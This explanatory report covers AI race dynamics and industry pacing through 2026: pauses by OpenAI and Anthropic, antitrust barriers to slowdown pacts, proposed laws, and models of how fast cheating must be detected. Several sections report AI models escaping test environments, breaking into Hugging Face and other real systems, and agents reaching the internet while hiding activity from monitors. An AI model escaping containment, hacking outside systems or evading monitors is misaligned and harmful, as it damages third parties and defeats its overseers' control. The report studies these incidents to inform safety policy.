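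Critics worried more about the change's effect on trust. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that AI companies' safety promises are worthless.

An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The employee also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. One critic replied in the comments that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding in more than a dozen conversations, and had said in almost all of them that the company should be held to it.

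Both accounts can be true. In an assurance game, a promise works by making others more confident that the promiser will be careful. If the written policy contained an exit clause while employees told people it was binding, outsiders have reason to trust the next promise less, even if it has no exit clause.

The companies' leaders have since made broader promises. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei has promised that Anthropic will stop if it can no longer build AI safely, but has not explained how he would recognise that point or why he would then stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, ends with a similar promise to abandon superintelligence altogether rather than achieve it at the cost of human control, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Breaches of these promises are harder to spot than breaches of the old pledge,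 because a company can continue for as long as it believes its safety work is good enough.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in the second half of 2026. The table lists the main cases.

| Company | Trigger | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its models broke into Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
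| OpenAI | The break-in and Astra's possible Critical cyber capability | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems | Cyber tests of unreleased models and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training, with some environments still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access in September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
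| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra did worse in safety tests | The model's public release | Described as held back on 18 November |

In the July incident, OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored the ability to run code, in a more secure way, then checked each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. It gave priority to moving safety and alignment research to the new environments.

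The slowdown ended gradually. On 18 August, a significant amount of work was still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI restarted the largest run ten days later but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI's disclosure of its incident prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models could reach the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident with a Claude model on 4 August.

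Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal cyber tests. By 31 August, both kinds of test had resumed, along with most of the paused training. Some higher-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better system for detecting escape attempts. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes the training pause as similar to OpenAI's two-week pause but apparently smaller. Anthropic did not say how much of its training had stopped, so outsiders can't measure the difference.

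Anthropic had already made a change that may have been more expensive. In April, before these incidents, it froze all changes to its production reinforcement-learning environments for about a month because it was creating new ones faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using and removed those until they were fixed. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

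The spring effort fits the precautionary idea better than the August pauses because Anthropic acted on signs that its precautions were falling behind, rather than on a break-in. But the effort froze changes to training environments, not training itself. It also failed to prevent the incidents reported in July, partly because Anthropic had concentrated on its own systems and done too little to monitor tests by outside companies.

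OpenAI's September pause began about three weeks after the company restarted its largest training run under stricter rules. A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors.

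The pause therefore uncovered real weaknesses and showed that the August repairs had been incomplete. OpenAI again decided for itself when the new repairs were good enough. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

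Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of restraint because it affected a product customers could have bought. OpenAI gave up the planned release in late September after the model showed poorer safety results, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). In November, OpenAI still described the model as held back.

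### What restraint cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that caution has hurt them commercially. The Free Press Journal reports OpenAI's claim that the September pause hurt its competitive position, and that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but thinks that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice. None of them gives a figure for lost revenue or customers.

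The effect on Astra's release is also hard to measure. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the release date had been unclear even before the slowdown. Astra reached its first customers 27 days later. It came from OpenAI's largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 AI processors, and Brockman called it a "generational leap". The delay did not keep OpenAI from launching a leading model, but nobody outside the company can tell whether an earlier launch would have won it many more customers.

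A rough calculation shows why the cost might be too small to see. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled about 25 days. In Fudenberg and Koh's worked case, with one unit of time set at ten years, racing adds about 20% a year to a firm's own profit. A firm that stopped completely for 25 days would earn about 1.4% less than if it had continued. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training during the first pause, so its loss under these assumptions would be even smaller.

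In a race for one large prize, the same 25-day delay could be decisive. It is about 2% of a three-year race, and in the near-prize race that Han and colleagues studied, a developer only 1% faster than an otherwise equal rival wins everything. The 2026 pauses are therefore weak evidence of how much a developer would lose by stopping shortly before a breakthrough, when the pressure to continue would be greatest.

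The pauses also overlapped. Anthropic stopped some of its training in the same summer as OpenAI, so neither company held back while its closest rival worked entirely as usual. Even if their relative positions had stayed the same, this would not show a developer can safely pause alone.

It is also unclear how much either company was willing to sacrifice for everyone else's safety. A developer whose models have just broken into other companies' systems has selfish reasons to stop, such as legal liability, its reputation and the security of its own network. In the two-firm example, this is like making racing more harmful to the firm itself, so that it has reason to be cautious even if it doesn't care about others. A better test would be a long pause over a danger that mostly threatened outsiders, while competitors visibly moved ahead. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest,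 but the company still had Astra to sell.

### Whether good practice spreads

A developer that is careful alone might still gain if its rivals copy it. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safety practices instead of weakening them. It hoped its Responsible Scaling Policy would start such a race. Within a few months of the policy's announcement, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Some companies later introduced filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic believes the voluntary policies helped shape these rules.

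Amodei's explanation begins with recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. When a candidate accepts for that reason, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

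The two-firm prisoner's dilemma at the beginning of this report shows how large the effect would have to be. Each firm's payoff was 20 higher from racing than from caution, whatever its rival did. Suppose a firm that races against a careful rival loses staff and customers to it, which lowers the racing firm's payoff by a fixed amount and raises the careful firm's by the same amount. If that amount is more than 20, both firms do best by being careful. Once both are careful, neither gains staff or customers from the other, but either would lose some by going back to racing.

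This works only if recruits and customers can see what a company does. They can read a published policy, but they would struggle to judge how carefully a company runs its training. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, so candidates have a reason to praise its practices whether or not they care about them. Its rivals may then overestimate how much a practice matters to recruits, although he thinks the effects are usually good.

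Mowshowitz's main objection is that when Anthropic develops frontier AI to set an example, it also encourages its rivals to develop AI faster. Its strategy therefore speeds up both the race toward better safety practices and the race toward superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the safety gains don't justify a faster race to superintelligence. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can lead by example from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front.

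The models discussed earlier support part of this objection. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an extra competitor usually makes the race more dangerous. A careful company that joins the frontier therefore has to improve its rivals' practices enough to make up for the pressure it adds. Nobody can observe how fast those rivals would have moved without it, but if they would have moved just as fast, the company adds little pressure and the argument for setting an example is much stronger.

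Bad examples may spread in the same way. After Anthropic dropped its pledge, Mowshowitz asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. OpenAI published principles without the promise to step aside about two months later, though there is no evidence that Anthropic's decision led to OpenAI's.

The events of July 2026 are better evidence of good practice spreading than the similar frameworks are, because Anthropic says it investigated because of OpenAI's disclosure. That investigation led to Anthropic's own disclosure and pauses. This did not require OpenAI to be ahead of Anthropic, or recruits or customers to pass the message on.

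## Agreements between companies and the laws that could bind them

A developer that copies a rival's good practice can drop it when competition gets harder. An agreement between developers might hold them to it longer, and a law could bind even those that never agreed. In the second half of 2026, people at the top of the leading AI companies asked for both.

### The July statement and Amodei's three steps

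In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the world may need "the option to buy time" as companies automate AI research, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the signatories made no commitments about their own work.

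The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge can help in an assurance game, where a firm holds back only if it is confident enough that its rivals will too. But employees can want a slowdown while their employers keep competing. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that no individual actor was willing to stop alone.

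Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further on 12 September and asked for a slowdown. He gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. He also feared that more capable models might repeat the Hugging Face break-in, and thought such models might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

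Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when some people first called for one. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about how advanced systems go wrong. He believes an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their makers intend.

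His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

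Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second depends on its rivals and, for some kinds of coordination, on government support. The third depends on states such as China, with which the White House has since moved towards setting up an incident hotline.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that the heads of the other leading companies responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. OpenAI also promised to bring in outside evaluators. None of the three men named a speed, a trigger or a date. The only practical commitment from that weekend was to let evaluators in, and Mowshowitz reports that the companies have since given them less access than an employee has.

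### The precedent of Asilomar

Scientists have agreed to postpone research before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody had shown that either was dangerous. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

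In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that required stricter containment for experiments that seemed more hazardous. They still ruled out a few experiments altogether. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants.

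Amodei's plan follows a similar path from voluntary restraint to common standards to outside enforcement, but the biologists had an easier task. Their moratorium covered a short, specific list of experiments and lasted only months. Most of them worked at universities and depended on public money, which gave the government a simple way to enforce the rules. A scientist who waited risked being second to publish. Genentech, the first company to build its business on the technique, was not founded until 1976. The guidelines did not legally bind private companies.

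Berg himself doubted that others could repeat the exercise late in a technology's development. He argued in a 2008 *Nature* essay that publicly funded scientists should act as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research.

AI is well past that point. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a far larger prize than the biologists of 1974 had to give up. In the two-firm example at the start of this report, a larger prize for racing alone raised the level of risk at which a firm would hold back.

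### Why a pact to slow down may be illegal

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from before the events of 2026, describes several ways for AI developers to pause when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities. In the loosest version, they pause voluntarily under public pressure. In a stricter version, they agree in advance to pause, and in another they share an auditor and all pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. In the strictest, the law requires them to run the tests and to pause if a model fails. The proposal names antitrust law as one of the main obstacles.

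The obstacle in the United States is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare agreements to produce less, as illegal per se, regardless of their effects. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

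A pact to slow AI development could count as an agreement to produce less. Customers would get weaker products than they would under competition, and the companies would save the cost of training better ones. Because of those savings, rivals might want to slow down together even if AI were perfectly safe, which makes a safety pact hard to distinguish from a cartel.

A good motive may not protect an agreement between companies from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court heard a case about the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and unsafe structures. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and left it to Congress to make any exceptions to the law.

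Holland & Knight expects a court to view a joint promise to slow capabilities very differently from a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to choose its own timetable. The research investment is legally safer, but it does nothing to stop the companies from racing.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would also probably give no protection to AI companies that each promised to slow their own capability research. Congress passed the original act in 1984 to encourage joint research, and later extended it to joint production and standard setting. It requires courts to judge a genuine research venture by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government in time, anyone who wins a lawsuit over the venture can collect only actual damages instead of the usual triple amount. Three AI companies could therefore set up a shared safety laboratory with some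 protection, but the act's definition of a joint venture leaves out most agreements that restrict a partner's other research.

Companies were worried about antitrust law before Amodei's essay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside frontier developers that working with competitors could attract antitrust regulators, and notes that Anthropic had asked for official guidance on what companies may do together. In 2026, when Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

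### The lawsuit of 18 September

Six days after the essay appeared, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

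The consumers' case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or inside witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. As evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, they cite Amodei's statement that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, which the plaintiffs present as evidence of intent.

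A Section 1 case would be weakest in showing that the companies had an agreement. Companies may lawfully slow down on their own, and similar behaviour by several rivals doesn't break Section 1 unless they agreed on it. When Altman said "I agree with Dario", he may have been accepting a deal or just giving an opinion. Nobody named a pace, so it is hard to say what the companies would have agreed to.

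The vagueness of the September endorsements therefore gives the companies a good legal defence, though it also makes the endorsements a poor safety norm. A pact with a clear trigger, a measured speed limit and penalties for cheating would do far more to prevent a race, but it would also give plaintiffs what they currently lack. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the case was still pending in mid-November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same lawsuit.

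### Whether companies need a waiver

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree publicly about the law on safety coordination between companies. Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver for it. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that his company saw no need for a waiver and had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared the talks to airlines helping each other on safety.

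The two companies may have different agreements in mind. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's waiver as permission for competitors to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, the talks Lehane described seem to concern cooperation on safety, without a broader agreement to slow or halt development. If so, both companies could be right. Airlines share information about accidents, but they would be in serious legal trouble if they agreed to cut flights.

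The three companies are also discussing an industry standards body. Altman reportedly told OpenAI employees that they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. A common standard might slow everyone down without any agreement on speed, for example by requiring a test that takes two months. The 1984 act, as amended, gives some protection to standards organisations with open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part. A body run by three market leaders would have trouble qualifying for that protection.

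Federal officials and lawmakers have shown little enthusiasm for a broad antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a much narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Bloomberg reported in September that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill. As described, it would not allow companies to agree on a slower pace of development, so the second step of Amodei's plan would be no safer legally than it is now.

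### A law in five parts

A law avoids the antitrust problem because companies that obey it have not made an agreement with each other. It also binds developers that would refuse to sign an agreement. Amodei had already written in September that regulation covering every US frontier developer would be the most effective way to pace development. Because laws take time, he wrote, companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime.

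On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined what such a law should contain. Hot Air, which is hostile to the plan, summarises its five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or testers they license would examine models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, its training or its internal use.
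- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to build future frontier models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could lengthen the period substantially.
- An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It would block models that passed a threshold without them, even if they posed no imminent danger.

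The waiting period resembles the AI Futures Project's rule that only models at least nine months old may do AI research, but is no more than a third as long. Ignoring training time, a 60-day wait would let up to six successive models a year each help build the next, compared with barely more than one under a nine-month wait. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI considers Amodei's periods "too fast" and thinks the proposals would still let progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

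The last part avoids some of the measurement problems of fixed computing shares, but it requires an agency to know which models are dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably judge this case by case. They fear that companies would continue dangerous development "with a stamp of approval". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further, permanently outlawing AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

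Amodei says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following his principles voluntarily, including delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. One sceptic on social media called this a missed deadline presented as moral restraint. Outsiders can't tell whether the sceptic is right, because only Anthropic knows the original schedule and the reason for the delay.

The company's lobbying is easier to check. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but points out that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei explicitly rejects such a limit in his fifth principle and opposes broad federal override of state laws. Bullock predicts that Anthropic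 will keep opposing strong legislation in practice. As a test, he proposes that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say whether it supports it.

### The objection that pacing protects incumbents

Amodei's critics on the right suspect he wants a cartel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, telling the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He dared them to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know the campaign was a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Ferguson accused the companies of "moat digging".

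Il Foglio argues that a burden Anthropic accepts alone is a cost, but that it becomes an advantage if the government also imposes it on competitors who find it harder to bear. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. The economist Bruce Yandle called the usual alliance behind such rules "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and the bootleggers who quietly supported them because they profited from the ban. In Il Foglio's view, Amodei plays both parts, because he makes the moral case for rules and stands to profit from them.

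Audits are a good example, because much of their cost doesn't depend on a company's size. A $5 million audit would take 10% of a year's revenue from a company that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% from one that earns $50 billion. Townhall contrasts audit costs with product liability, which grows with what a product does, and points out that Amodei's September essay doesn't mention product liability.

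Amodei replies that the regulation he supports applies entirely or mostly to frontier companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and have either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual AI research spending. A start-up that could barely afford the audit in the example would be exempt.

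Hot Air objects that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress also defines frontier models by the 10^25 figure, although today's leading models use about a hundred times as much computing. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. The lower figure would catch few small companies if a bill kept the revenue and spending tests from the June framework, but without those tests the objection would be strong.

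In his second essay, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new rules. He doesn't think liability alone would ensure safety, and wants regulation as well. Askell and colleagues' point that catastrophes can cost more than a company can pay supports his view.

The charge of self-interest is probably partly true, but it is a weaker objection than the critics suggest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues noted that companies have a selfish reason to support any rule that frees them from a race they dislike. In their model, fewer competitors also make AI safer, so a barrier to new companies could be good for the incumbents and for everyone else. Polborn's model gave the opposite result, and neither model includes the higher prices that customers would pay. People who think the danger is small should worry mainly about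 those prices, while people who think it is large might accept a more concentrated industry. They would then have reason to insist that the companies don't write or enforce the rules themselves.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the last point from the other political side. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, and says a race between a few unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he objects to trusting the industry to police itself, especially when the man proposing it runs the company that is currently winning.

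A rule's design affects which companies it burdens most. A rule that blocks models above a capability threshold restricts the leaders first, because their models reach it first, and gives followers time to catch up. A licence that every developer must buy puts followers at a disadvantage instead. Open models are harder to regulate because users can remove safeguards after downloading the weights. A developer such as Meta might therefore be unable to meet a requirement that Anthropic can meet by monitoring its customers, which would give Anthropic an advantage even if the requirement were sensible.

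### Who is bound, and what a breach costs

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Milestones for the accord followed on 3 December, but it remains voluntary. A company that ignored it would not face a fine, but would risk embarrassment and displeasing an administration that buys AI and controls chip exports.

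State laws are binding but mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported both, and a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The European Commission can fine developers or restrict a model's sale.

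| Instrument | Who is bound | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (2026) | Nobody legally; six companies signed | Reputation and political favour |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with the main duties for those with over $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers above 10^26 operations | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
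| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 could make a voluntary promise binding, because a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published framework. But the developer writes the framework and may change it if it publishes its reasons. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can thus keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the state doesn't enforce.

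The fines look small compared with what a company could gain by racing. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine in about ten minutes. The European maximum, 3% of revenue, would cost the same company $1.5 billion, which is large enough for a board to take seriously. But in the two-firm prisoner's dilemma, the penalty had to exceed 20 before caution became the better choice. If the payoffs in that example stand for revenue, a 3% fine on a lone racer's 100 would be only 3, even if the regulator always caught the violation.

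The power to block a model works differently, because a developer gains nothing by rushing a system that it is not allowed to release or use. This is a good argument for the blocking powers in Amodei's second essay and for the European power to restrict sales. It also explains why it matters so much whether an agency can block a model only to prevent an imminent catastrophe, as in the October draft, or whenever the model lacks the required safeguards.

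### How well companies kept earlier promises

The accord is the latest of several voluntary schemes, and researchers have measured how companies performed under two of them. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing their models before release and protecting their weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on these commitments, using what the companies had made public.

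OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protection. Some companies may protect their weights well and, reasonably, not publish how. But rivals and governments can't rely on a promise if they can't check whether a company is keeping it.

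The commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 come closer to a precautionary norm. The companies promised to publish frameworks that define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Twelve companies later published frameworks.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could close many of the gaps with existing practices. The study graded what companies wrote, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The standard is also demanding, since it comes from industries with decades more experience.

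The most serious gaps were nearly universal. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify the capability at which they would pause development. They had promised in Seoul to stop in extreme cases, but most had not written down what those cases were.

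## Detecting a developer that breaks the norm

A company that writes down exactly when it will stop can still ignore its rule in private. In January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*.

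His doubt leads to the common objection that nobody can enforce a norm if its breaches are invisible. Rivals can test a released model, but a company can train a stronger one and use it internally for months. For example, rivals could not test GPT-6.1 Astra while OpenAI was holding it back. Whether such secrecy ruins a norm depends on the detection lag, the time between a developer secretly speeding up and its rivals finding out.

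### How quickly rivals must find out

In the basic Fudenberg–Koh model, two firms see each other's speed immediately. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also includes a version in which each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until the firm deploys the result. Until then, the new capability earns no profit and creates no danger. If one firm secretly speeds up, its rival keeps to the slower pace until the lag has passed and then races too, but the cheater permanently keeps the lead it has built by then.

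Fudenberg and Koh find that the effect of the detection lag depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is below the lower of the model's two cutoffs, pacing fails even if firms discover cheating almost at once. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag, because a firm would rather pace than race even if its rival never found out. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is below a limit.

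The earlier worked case shows how this limit behaves. As before, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. To keep the algebra short, suppose the disaster rate is a constant h whenever capability is above the safety level. Permanent pacing is worth 0.4. A cheater gets 1/(2+h) if its rival responds at once and 1/(1.5+h) if its rival never does. With a lag of L, its payoff is a weighted average of the two:

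w/(2+h) + (1−w)/(1.5+h), where w = e^(−(1.5+h)L)

A longer lag shifts the weight towards the second, larger payoff. Cheating starts to pay when the average exceeds 0.4.

| Disaster rate | Cheating, if caught at once | Cheating, if never caught | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
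| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit |

When the disaster rate falls by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, the longest tolerable lag shrinks to about a seventh of its previous length. A lower rate makes cheating more profitable whether or not the rival finds out, so the rival has to respond much sooner to make cheating not worthwhile.

These lags are in the model's units of time. On the scale used earlier, with one unit equal to ten years, the limit would be about six years at 0.9 and ten and a half months at 0.6. If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, one unit would be one year, and the limits would be about seven months and one month. Because the parameters are only illustrative, the ratio between the limits is more informative than either figure.

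Firms are only as cautious as they think the danger warrants, so the developers least worried about disaster need the closest monitoring and are probably the least willing to accept it. For the same reason, a detection scheme that was fast enough just after the Hugging Face break-in might become too slow as the memory fades and firms worry less.

Secret development is more dangerous in reality than in the model. The AI models that broke into Hugging Face were in a test environment at the time. If secret development were dangerous from the start, cheating would be somewhat less attractive, but it would also endanger everyone else before they knew about it.

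Fast detection can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is still an equilibrium however long detection takes. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, and suggest an embedded evaluator as one way to do it.

### When faster news backfires

*Racing to Ruin* examines a different detection problem. In its model, stopping is permanent, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. A firm that has stopped wants its rival to find out quickly, because until then the rival keeps racing, which takes profits from the firm that stopped and prolongs the danger.

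In one of the paper's examples, the disaster rate is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. If news takes more than 15 units of time on average, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. If news arrives faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. At a disaster rate of 0.6, the same formula gives a limit of 7 units, so here too detection must be faster when the danger is smaller.

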